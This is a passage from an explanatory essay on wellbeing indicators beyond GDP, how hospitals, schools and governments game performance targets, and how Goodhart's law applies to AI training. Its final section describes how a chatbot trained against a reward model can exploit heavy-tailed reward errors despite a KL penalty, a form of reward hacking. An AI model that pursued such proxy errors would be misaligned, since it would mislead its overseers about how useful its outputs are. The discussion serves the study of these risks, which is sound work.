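In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring economic performance and social progress. In its 2009 report, the commission argued that statistical systems should shift their emphasis from production to people's wellbeing, and put wellbeing in the context of sustainability. For sustainability it favoured a dashboard, a set of indicators reported side by side without combining them. It compared a single index to a car gauge that adds the current speed to the remaining fuel, which would be useless to a driver who needs to know both numbers.

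The OECD and several national governments went on to build dashboards of this kind. The most ambitious is the one that the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, of which Stiglitz was also a member, published in May 2026. It has 31 indicators:

| Part of the dashboard | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
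| Current wellbeing | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness, fine particles in city air |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 per cent, women's hourly earnings relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Produced capital, trust in other people, environmental assets |

Nearly half of the 31 indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015, so the data are already collected in many countries. Life satisfaction is one of the 31. The sustainability indicators are meant to detect growth that depletes the resources it depends on. A country that cuts down its forests to sell the timber adds to its GDP but reduces its environmental assets.

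A dashboard avoids the arbitrary weights of the HDI by leaving the weighing to the reader, but this also makes it easy to ignore. If life expectancy rises while loneliness and emissions get worse, a minister can point to the first and an opponent to the other two. Statistical offices also publish GDP every quarter, while several of the 31 indicators arrive two to four years late, by which time a government may have left office.

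The expert group recognised the problem and recommended developing a few headline indicators to go with the dashboard, but could not agree on any. It described two candidates. One starts from household disposable income per person and adjusts it for inequality, relative to a fixed reference level. The group left the exact formula open, but a simple version would be:

adjusted income = income × (1 − G) / (1 − G_ref)

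Here G is the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. With a reference level of 0.36, a country with an income of $20,000 would score about $17,200 if its Gini were 0.45 and about $21,900 if it were 0.30. The other candidate applies further penalties where health, environmental quality or other dimensions fall short of a benchmark. Researchers have estimated how much income people would give up for a longer life, but such estimates do not yet exist for most other dimensions.

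Both proposed indicators start from income, so growth that households share evenly would raise them just as it raises GDP. They would show when growth went only to the rich, and the broader one would also show some of growth's side effects. But if satisfaction in rich countries has stalled because people compare themselves with one another or get used to what they have, neither indicator would show the stall.

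The disagreement has carried over into the talks between governments, which began in May 2026, led by Spain and Guyana. More than 160 governments, organisations and other contributors submitted views over the summer. The resulting September paper showed that opinion was divided among having no headline number, a few, and a single composite index (United Nations, 2026). Malaysia has since joined Spain in leading the talks, and in November the two countries released a roadmap towards negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

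Bizikova and Adhikari, who reviewed reactions to the expert group's proposal, found the same split among commentators. Some think that only a single number can compete with GDP, and others that a single number would defeat the purpose of moving beyond it. Both seem to have a point. GDP became influential partly because Gilbert's version of it did not require agreement on what is good for people, whereas any headline indicator of wellbeing does. The governments may be able to agree on a dashboard because it leaves that question largely open.

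### Pricing a point of life satisfaction

The British Treasury has gone further than most governments in using life satisfaction to evaluate policy. Its Green Book tells civil servants how to weigh the costs and benefits of a proposal, and in 2021 it added guidance on wellbeing. The unit is the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on the scale from 0 to 10, for one person, for one year:

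WELLBYs = change in satisfaction × number of people × years

The guidance values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from the value the Treasury already placed on a year of good health, and the upper from estimates of how much income raises life satisfaction.

Suppose a council is considering a £2 million scheme to coach 1,000 unemployed people, and expects 200 of them to find work two years earlier than they otherwise would. Oparina and colleagues associate unemployment with a loss of 0.45 points of life satisfaction, so the scheme would produce 200 × 0.45 × 2 = 180 WELLBYs. At £13,000 each, these are worth £2.34 million, which is more than the scheme costs. At £10,000 each, they are worth £1.8 million, which is less than it costs, though other benefits such as higher tax receipts could make up the difference. If half of the 200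 jobs would have gone to other unemployed people, the gain falls to 90 WELLBYs, which are worth less than the scheme costs even at £16,000 each.

The council can now compare the coaching with a youth club or a new bus route, even though they have no obvious common unit. It can also count benefits that people never pay for. But the Treasury's price of £13,000 for a one-point rise in one person's satisfaction for a year may be too low. At a gradient of 0.4, an extra £1,000 a year adds about 0.013 points to the satisfaction of someone who earns £30,000. Buying a full point for a year through small rises in many people's incomes would then cost about £75,000, nearly six times the Treasury's figure. If that gradient is right, schemes will fail appraisal even when they would raise satisfaction more than leaving the money with taxpayers. If people also judge their income against other people's,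 so that part of the benefit is lost when everyone's income rises together, the right price is higher still.

The Treasury's figure is defensible if income has a much larger causal effect on life satisfaction than comparisons between richer and poorer people suggest. But uncertainty about the size of that effect makes it hard to tell both whether growth raises satisfaction and what a point of satisfaction is worth.

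### Whether budgets moved

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP concedes that earlier alternatives to GDP have had little political traction. It thinks that they last when governments build them into routine work, especially budgeting, and cites the wellbeing budgets of New Zealand and Ireland, Bhutan's gross national happiness framework and the use of wellbeing indicators in Italian and British budget planning. These examples are evidence that procedures changed, but they do not establish that governments spent money differently as a result.

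New Zealand is the most famous case. Its 2019 Wellbeing Budget organised spending around priorities such as mental health and child poverty, and included a NZ$1.9 billion mental health package, a substantial sum for a country of five million people. However, a government inquiry had called for a major expansion of mental health services the year before, and a conventional budget might well have funded one. The framework was also easy to abandon. After the 2023 election, a new coalition dropped the wellbeing label from its first budget and put tax cuts at the centre.

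Wales tried to make the change harder to undo by writing it into law. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and created a commissioner to hold them to this duty. In 2019 the Welsh first minister cancelled a motorway relief road around Newport that a planning inspector had supported and the commissioner had opposed. The cancellation is some evidence that the Act affects decisions, but the first minister cited the road's cost as well as the environmental damage, so it is unclear whether he would have decided differently without the Act.

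The British government tracks 59 wellbeing indicators and links them to the Green Book, according to the United Nations. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators in the new dashboard to its own statistics. Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari (2026) conclude that statistical offices can assemble data for many of the indicators, and that the greatest challenge is getting governments to use them in investment decisions.

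Governments and researchers could gather better evidence on whether wellbeing frameworks change budgets. A finance ministry could publish how it would have ranked competing proposals with and without the wellbeing analysis. Researchers could check whether spending on mental health or early childhood rose faster in countries that adopted a framework than in similar countries that did not. If few proposals changed rank and spending followed the same path in both groups, the frameworks would mostly have changed how governments describe their budgets.

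### The case against a happiness target

*Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007), by Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, economists who have done much of the research on happiness, opposes making life satisfaction a government performance target. It argues that researchers can learn from satisfaction surveys partly because little depends on the answers. Once the average becomes an official goal, governments have a reason to manipulate it and citizens have a reason to answer strategically.

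Frey and Stutzer also object on principle to maximising a happiness index, because it treats citizens as sources of data for a planner, when in a democracy citizens are supposed to decide for themselves what they want. They add that politicians are not benevolent planners. They would rather use happiness research to find out which institutions, such as referendums or strong local government, serve people well, and to inform public debate, leaving the choice to voters.

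Governments have reasons to manipulate any official statistic, including GDP and unemployment figures. The usual remedy is an independent statistical office, which helps prevent crude falsification. But average life satisfaction is unusually vulnerable to manipulation because even a decade of 2 per cent growth should raise it by only about 0.08 points. If one respondent in ten overstated their satisfaction by two points, the average would rise by 0.2. A government could also produce an apparent improvement by moving the question from just after one about household finances to the start of the survey.

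Strategic answers from individuals are less of a concern. In a survey of 1,000 people, someone who answers 0 instead of 7 lowers the average by only 0.007, and most people don't know in advance that they will be in the sample. The risk is greater if a party or a union urges all its supporters to protest through the survey, or if people come to see the question as a vote on the government and answer it that way, which they might do without meaning to deceive.

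The stronger reply is that a government can use satisfaction data without targeting the national average. With the WELLBY, an official compares people who went through a scheme with similar people who did not, so changing where a question appears in the national survey would not help the scheme pass. This also answers part of the objection of principle, since elected ministers still choose between the options. But it creates a temptation to manipulate the appraisal instead of the survey. The council that wants its coaching scheme can assume that 250 people will find work instead of 200, or that no one else will lose a job as a result, and such assumptions get much less public scrutiny than a national statistic.

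## How institutions game the numbers they are judged by

A council that inflates its job forecasts to get a scheme approved is gaming its appraisal, which means improving a proxy in ways that do not serve its aim. Institutions have a similar incentive whenever they face a performance target, which is a level of a proxy that they must reach, with rewards or penalties attached. Hospitals, schools and governments have all gamed such targets. Some of those targets still achieved much of their purpose, so evidence of gaming does not settle whether a target was worth having.

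### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Economists had estimated how the money stock moved with national income and interest rates. These estimates seemed to show which interest rate would produce a chosen rate of monetary growth, but they soon stopped working. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

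Charles Goodhart was then an economist at the Bank of England. Some weakening of the old relationships was unsurprising after the oil shock and rising inflation of 1973–74. But in a recollection reprinted in *goodharts law* (2018), he says the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He intended the remark as a throwaway joke, but it became known as Goodhart's law.

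Nobody had to cheat for this to happen. Banks and their customers changed what they did when the rules and interest rates changed, and a relationship that had held while nobody was steering by it no longer held. (Statisticians have since given Goodhart's law more exact forms.)

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the same decade. His conclusion, now known as Campbell's law, was that the more officials rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

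One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that a police force solves. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which corrupts the number. They could also catch a burglar in the act and offer him a lighter punishment for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he had probably not committed. The second practice is a reversal, because the clearance rate rises while justice gets worse. Campbell took such cases seriously but acknowledged that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

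### Why a bonus for one task can harm another

Suppose a school wants its teachers to raise test scores, but also to encourage curiosity and clear writing, which the tests hardly measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this kind of problem, in which one person does several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. They assume that people will do a fair amount of work for a fixed wage. A bonus then makes people work harder and changes how they divide their time.

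In an invented example that fits the model, a teacher on a fixed salary spends 20 hours a week on tested skills and 20 on everything else. With a bonus for test scores, the teacher spends 28 hours on tested skills and 16 on the rest. Total effort rises from 40 hours to 44, but each extra hour on tested skills takes half an hour from the rest. Whether the pupils gain depends on how much the untested hours are worth.

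| Value of an untested hour (a tested hour = 1) | Total value on a fixed salary | Total value with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 76 |

Test scores rise by the same amount in every row. In the last row this is a reversal, and nobody looking only at the scores could tell it from the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best size for the bonus, which in slightly simplified notation is:

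best bonus = (B₁ − s × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × k)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra tested hour and an extra untested hour, and s is the number of untested hours lost for each tested hour gained, here 0.5. In the lower half, r is the teacher's dislike of risk, σ² is the random error in the test scores, and k measures how quickly extra teaching of tested skills becomes a burden. A noisier test calls for a smaller bonus. The upper half determines whether there should be a bonus at all. If an untested hour is worth three times a tested one, there should be no bonus, however accurate the test.

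Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case in which the worker doesn't mind how they divide their hours between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the unmeasured task is essential. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the effort away from the essential one, so a fixed wage is best. They suggest this is why so few employment contracts include the strong incentives that simpler economic models recommend.

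However, s can also be negative. If children who read well are easier to teach to think, a bonus for reading scores could lead to more teaching of both. In the model, whether a target does harm therefore depends on whether the measured work competes with the unmeasured work or supports it, which has to be established from evidence.

### Four ways to meet a target

A hospital with a target for its waiting list can respond in at least four ways.

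| Response | What the hospital might do | What happens to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Open its operating theatres on Saturdays | They get treatment sooner |
| Diverted effort | Move doctors from follow-up clinics to first appointments | New patients gain and existing ones lose |
| Selection of easy cases | Accept simple operations and turn away risky ones | Easy cases gain and hard cases lose |
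| Falsification | Change the dates in its records | Nobody gets treatment sooner |

Only the first serves the aim, and the other three are gaming. Falsification alone usually produces a stall. Diverted effort and selection produce a reversal if the losers lose more than the others gain. A large hospital may well do all four at once in different departments.

Targets can also give managers a reason to do less than they could. Soviet planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output, so a factory director who greatly exceeded the plan would face a much harder one. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote the advice that a wise director fulfils 105 per cent of the plan but never 125. They compare the Soviet system with the one the British government introduced for English health services in the early 2000s, which they call "targets and terror".

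### Targets and terror in the English health service

From 2001 the Department of Health gave English hospitals and other parts of the National Health Service (NHS) yearly star ratings, based on about 50 kinds of target, a few of which mattered most. The department published the ratings, and managers of poorly rated organisations risked losing their jobs.

The reported results were impressive. The share of patients spending more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. Some ambulance services had reached as few as 40 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but once the eight-minute response became a key target, the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent. According to the official figures, almost nobody in England was waiting over a year for a planned hospital admission by March 2003. In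 Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10, 16 and 22 per cent.

Bevan and Hood collected evidence that some of this improvement was not real. An official study found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of responses they recorded jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply. Auditors found that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, though some of these adjustments were honest mistakes by junior staff.

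Other hospitals met the targets by technically correct means. Some kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds to meet a target of getting patients into a bed within 12 hours. There were also anecdotal reports that publishing death rates made surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients. Since only about 2 per cent of patients die, a single extra death can badly damage a surgeon's figures for the year.

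In the worst case that Bevan and Hood describe, a major hospital met its target for new eye patients by diverting effort from follow-up appointments, which had no target. It cancelled and delayed follow-ups, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This almost certainly left the hospital's eye patients worse off overall, because slightly shorter waits for a first appointment cannot make up for that loss of sight.

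Patient surveys offer a rough check on how much of the overall improvement was real. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients were in and out within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients said that they had been. That gap is large even if some patients misjudged the time. The share of patients who said so had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, which suggests that waits did get shorter, but by less than hospitals reported. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knew how much of the reported gain was genuine, because the government had never audited the figures systematically.

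### Comparing England with Scotland

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) uses a better method to answer the question. It compares how waits changed in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004, which removes any influence that affected both countries equally. The two had a common health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own. England then set a maximum wait for planned admissions of 18 months by March 2001, falling in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland did not adopt this regime.

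The targets reduced the average wait by an estimated 13 days, and by 55 days for patients at the 90th percentile of waiting times. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer. English hospitals also admitted 11 per cent more planned patients than they otherwise would have, without treating fewer emergencies or sending patients home sooner. This looks like real improvement, since a hospital that only tampers with its list has no need to treat more people.

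Most of the 13-day difference comes from Scotland, however. The published coefficients imply that the average English wait fell by only four or five days, while the average Scottish wait rose by about eight. The estimate therefore holds only if English waits would have lengthened in the same way without the targets. That is plausible, because waits were also lengthening in Wales and Northern Ireland. Propper and colleagues also report that Besley, Bevan and Burchardi compared England with Wales and found that targets shortened waits. An earlier paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found that targets shortened waits whichever waiting-list data it used, though the size of the effect varied.

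Propper and colleagues also checked whether the targets harmed patients. Relative to Scotland, the share of English patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points, and the share among emergency heart-attack patients fell by 2.1 points. But English hospitals under more pressure from the targets had neither higher nor lower death rates than those under less. This suggests that the targets did not make hospital care noticeably more dangerous, and that something else may have caused the fall in death rates relative to Scotland.

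Hospitals gamed their waiting lists to some extent. They could suspend patients who were not ready for surgery, or remove them from the list, and neither group counted towards the target. For each extra percentage point of patients on its list who were about to miss the target, a hospital suspended about 2 per cent more patients and removed nearly 3 per cent more, but it also admitted just under 1 per cent more.

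Propper and colleagues suggest that these removals were either proper maintenance of the list or too few to affect overall results. That may be right, but their measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated. They would miss anyone whom a hospital wrongly removed from the list and who never had the operation. They would also miss the 25 people who lost their sight, because the study measured deaths.

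### The four-hour target and survival

The target for emergency departments is the strongest evidence that a target can work even while people game it. From December 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the figure to 95 per cent. There was no comparison country and no systematic record of waits from before the policy.

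Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, graphed how long patients stayed and found a large spike just before four hours. They estimated the smooth curve they would have expected without the four-hour target, and used the difference to work out how many patients hospitals had hurried through. For patients in the affected range, the target cut the average wait by 21 minutes. Patients who left within four hours only because of the target waited an average of 59 minutes less.

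Hospitals achieved this partly by gaming. They admitted about 12 per cent more of the affected patients to a ward, which stops the clock, but gave the extra patients hardly any additional treatment there. These admissions, which Gruber and colleagues call placeholders, raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5 per cent.

Yet the target also seems to have saved lives. Among affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent, or about one fewer death for every 250 patients. The effect shrank to 3 per cent after a year, perhaps because some of those saved were already very ill. Even if the benefit lasted only that year, the cost was around $43,000 per year of life gained, roughly the most that British health authorities usually consider worth paying.

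Two further comparisons suggest that shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, reduced mortality. Waits and mortality fell more for patients with more serious diagnoses, but their admissions did not rise more. When the wards were full, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but mortality fell by about the same amount. Consistent with this, a later study of more than 5 million patients in England found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission took six to eight hours, as HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED...* reports.

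Gruber and colleagues have to assume that the patients hospitals hurried were similar to those who still waited more than four hours. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, but that should make the target look less beneficial than it was. A more serious problem is that the data begin when the hospital records a patient's arrival, so the study would probably miss harm to people waiting in ambulances queuing outside, or at home for an ambulance stuck in that queue.

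In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, speed and survival supported each other here. Doctors cannot always tell who is in danger, so hurrying everyone got some patients with hidden infections or strokes to a specialist sooner. Waiting is also unpleasant in itself. A waiting-time target is therefore more closely tied to its aim than most targets are, and targets with a weaker link may not succeed as well.

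### Cheating teachers in Chicago

Test scores are less closely tied to what they are meant to measure. In 1996 the new leadership of Chicago's public schools made a standardised test much more important, especially for low-achieving pupils. Poor results could put a school on probation or make a pupil repeat a year.

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for teachers and administrators who had falsified test results. They had every answer that pupils aged about 8 to 14 gave between 1993 and 2000. They suspected a classroom if its scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and its answers also had an unlikely pattern, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils or correct answers to hard questions from pupils who had missed easy ones. Either sign alone could have an innocent explanation, but large temporary jumps in scores were far more common in classrooms with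 very suspicious answers than elsewhere. They used this excess to estimate how many classrooms had cheated.

They found serious cheating in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. After 1996, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but did not rise in the others. Teachers cheated less where it was harder to do, such as in mixed-age classes taking two different tests, and where fewer of their pupils' scores counted.

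In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt test their method. Students in about 120 classrooms took a different version of the test a few weeks after the first, under close supervision. Jacob and Levitt report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) that the suspected classrooms lost much of their earlier gains, while classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers kept almost all of theirs. This is unusually good evidence of falsification, because they chose the suspects before seeing the new results. The retest also cleared successful teachers whom a cruder check would have accused.

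The cheating raised pupils' scores without improving their knowledge. It may also have left some pupils worse off, because the school system used the same scores to decide who needed summer school, and a child with an inflated score could have missed out on help.

In an early estimate covered by The Chicago Reporter, the same researchers found that cheating explained no more than 10 per cent of the rise in the city's scores between 1993 and 1999. They assumed cheating in 2 per cent of classrooms. If twice as many were involved, cheating might explain up to a fifth of the rise. But Jacob and Levitt also cite studies showing that much of the gain under such policies did not carry over to other tests of apparently the same skills. Teachers seem to have diverted effort towards one test, and some schools placed more children in special education, where their scores might not count. Pupils therefore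 probably learned more than before, but a good deal less than the scores suggest.

### What the scandals leave out

Bevan and Hood drew their evidence of gaming mostly from official inquiries and anecdotes, and they call the discovery of gaming "largely serendipitous and haphazard". Campbell's examples came to light in much the same way. A hospital that meets its target by opening an extra operating theatre does not attract an inquiry, so a collection of scandals makes targets look worse than they are. But people who falsify records try not to be caught, so the collection also misses some gaming. These biases work in opposite directions, and counting scandals does not show which is larger.

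Random checks would be more informative, but they were rare and small. In 2002 auditors visited 41 English trusts and found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of them, or 7 per cent. Even if they chose the 41 at random, the true share across all trusts could easily have been anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent. They also found reporting errors at 19, which suggests carelessness was much more common than fraud.

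Studies that cover a whole system avoid this problem and give a more favourable picture. In the hospital studies the aim improved along with the proxy, and in Chicago only a small minority of classrooms cheated. But researchers cannot study what nobody recorded, and diverting effort towards a target tends to harm the work that goes unrecorded. The hospital results are therefore good evidence about waiting times and deaths, but weaker evidence about everything else hospitals do.

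### Growth figures and business rankings

Governments judged by a national statistic often control the office that produces it. Luis Martínez compared official GDP with satellite records of countries' brightness at night to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth (*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, 2022). Night-time light is a crude measure of output, but governments cannot alter the satellite records. For the same increase in light, more autocratic governments reported more growth. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 per cent, which would turn a true rate of 4.4 per cent into a reported rate of about 6 per cent.

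Martínez found little sign that the result arose because autocracies have differently structured economies that produce more output per unit of light. The exaggeration was also larger where governments had a stronger motive to exaggerate. It appeared mainly after countries became too rich to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans and no longer had a reason to look poor.

When a government overstates growth, the reported figure rises without a matching rise in output, which also distorts the comparison of growth with life satisfaction. If a country reports growth of 6 per cent a year but the true rate is 4.4 per cent, the relationship between income and satisfaction across individuals implies that satisfaction should rise by about 0.13 points less over 20 years. Overstated growth may therefore explain part of the missing gain in satisfaction in autocracies, but it cannot explain the stall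 in rich democracies.

Growth figures can be inflated without an order from the top, as they have been in China. Local officials have been rewarded for meeting growth and investment targets, and they also supplied the data. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song compared the local figures with tax receipts and other records that are harder to manipulate. The national statistics bureau knew that local figures were too high, and had been reducing them by an average of about 5 per cent of GDP. Chen and colleagues conclude that this was roughly enough until 2008, but that local officials then exaggerated more and the bureau did not increase its correction. The paper estimates that China's growth between 2010 and 2016 was almost two percentage points a year lower than the official rate.

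An international organisation can also come under pressure to alter its figures. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a firm, and governments competed to move up. In 2020 the bank found irregular changes to the data for four countries. Correcting them moved China from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition. An outside law firm concluded in 2021 that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position while the bank was seeking more capital from its members. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive at the time of the changes, rejected the findings about her own role. The bank then abandoned the report.

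China's higher rank was another case of a measure improving while nothing changed for the firms it was meant to describe. Someone who can alter a ranking can also use it to punish a country. Azerbaijan had been ranked too low in the 2020 edition, and the corrections moved it up from 34th to 28th.

### Political pressure on statisticians

Political leaders can also pressure the people who produce a statistic instead of altering the data. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed, without giving evidence, that the figures were rigged. The commissioner does not calculate the estimates, which the bureau routinely revises as late replies arrive from employers.

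The dismissal may make the next commissioner hesitate to publish bad news, or make the public suspect such hesitation even if the figures are reported honestly. Either would make the statistics less useful. The dismissal does not show that anyone has since altered an American statistic.

In 2007 Argentina's government replaced the officials in charge of the consumer price index, and for several years official inflation stayed near 10 per cent while independent estimates were more than twice as high. The International Monetary Fund censured the country in 2013. Later governments rebuilt the statistics institute, but in February 2026 its head, Marco Lavagna, resigned after the government postponed a new index that gave more weight to housing and utility bills. Given what happened after 2007, Argentines had good reason to wonder whether the new index would have shown higher inflation, although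 the government may have had sound technical reasons for the delay.

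## What happens when an optimiser pushes on an imperfect measure

Argentina's government deliberately interfered with its price index, but a proxy can also go wrong when everyone is honest, because anyone searching for the highest score is also unintentionally searching for the largest errors in the scoring. The harm depends on the errors and on the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely a system searches for ways to raise the proxy. AI training applies a lot of this pressure, and researchers can rerun the training under controlled conditions, which they can't do with a health service.

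### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a foundation scores grant applications, and each score is the application's true value plus an independent error:

score = value + error

If value and error both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), an application that scores 4 has an expected value of only 2. On average, half of its score is luck. In general:

expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

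With an error variance of 4, a score of 4 implies an expected value of just 0.8.

Searching more widely still helps. When error and value both have variance 1, the best-scoring of 100 applications scores about 3.5 on average and is worth about 1.8, whereas a perfect measure would have found one worth 2.5. The best-scoring of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and is worth 2.7. The gap between score and value grows from 1.8 points to 2.7, but so does the value of what the foundation funds.

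This result depends on very large errors being very rare. Suppose that one application in 100 goes to a careless assessor, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1.

| Score | Expected value, all errors small | Expected value, one assessor in 100 careless |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

About 93 per cent of applications scoring 4 had a careful assessor, compared with only about 9 per cent of those scoring 6. A foundation that funds only applications scoring around 6 is mostly selecting for careless assessors, and it would do much better to fund those scoring 4.

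The careless assessors' errors resemble a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of options scoring above a threshold approaches the average of all options as the threshold rises. In that limit, the foundation does no better on average than if it chose applications at random. If errors are independent with thin enough tails, and value has no upper limit, expected value keeps rising with the threshold.

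### Why staying close to the original model may not help

Companies that train chatbots often use a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human ratings, whose scores they then use to train the chatbot. They know that its scores contain errors, so they commonly penalise the chatbot for moving far from the model they started with. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

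KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the trained model's probability of giving answer x, and Q(x) is the original model's. Training maximises the average reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues show that penalising divergence from the original model does not reliably protect against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the original model gives an answer with a reward above 1,000 once in a billion times, purely because of an error in the reward model. If the trained model gives such answers once in a thousand times, its average reward rises by about 1, at a divergence of about 0.013. Suppose the original also gives an answer with a reward above a million once in 10¹⁸ times. If the trained model gives those once in a million times, its average reward rises by the same amount, at a divergence of about 0.00003. The divergence needed can be made arbitrarily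 small, and the chatbot becomes no more useful, because nearly all its answers are the same as before.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for such tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments and 16,000 that a chatbot had written, and searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. The rewards mostly looked thin-tailed, though the result for one set of random inputs was ambiguous. The search found no input worth exploiting. Giving the best one 1 per cent of the time would raise a chatbot's average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

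Thin tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on the value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which options worth between −1 and 1 have errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. The errors average zero at every value, so the proxy is unbiased. Yet a score of 20 almost certainly comes from a middling option with a huge error, because a real 20 is so much rarer. However high the score, the expected value stays around 1 or below. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it works out at 1, since the better middling options need slightly less luck.)

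That example could apply to human raters, who may well be most reliable when an answer is plainly excellent and least reliable when it is plausible but mediocre.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimisation can separate a proxy from its aim, and the noisy applications illustrate only one of them.

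In the regressional form, as in the foundation example, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with ability, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best. This form is the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them. For example, an application scoring 2 with an error variance of 1 has a higher expected value than one scoring 4 with an error variance of 4.

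In the extremal form, optimisation reaches cases unlike any in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. Being taller may help a basketball player within the ordinary range of heights, but someone nearly nine feet tall has trouble walking. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply as it becomes more powerful, often with little warning.

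The causal form arises when the person using the proxy breaks the relationship by intervening. Children in homes full of books tend to read well, partly because their parents like reading. A government that posts a box of books to every family raises the number of books but doesn't make the parents like reading more. Goodhart's monetary example is mostly of this form, because the authorities' attempt at control changed how banks and their customers behaved.

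The adversarial form requires someone else with different goals, such as the Chicago teachers who filled in their pupils' answers. Someone like this looks for cases where the proxy can improve without serving the aim, so an error in the proxy that would almost never matter by chance can matter a great deal.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional form doesn't resemble the original law. The second objection seems right. In the foundation example, the relationship between score and value stays the same, and people are only disappointed if they forget that half the score is noise. In the other three forms the relationship changes, so a discount calculated from past data will no longer be correct.

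### What happens to things the proxy leaves out

The errors so far have been random, but a proxy can also omit something entirely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a system that optimises some of the things people value and ignores the rest. They assume that:

- people value several attributes of the world, and more of any of them is better;
- the proxy rises with some of these attributes but omits at least one;
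- every attribute uses up a shared, limited resource;
- each attribute has a lowest possible level;
- the system keeps going until it cannot raise the proxy any further.

Under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the system could reduce it and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts. That would raise the score, so the system would not have finished optimising.

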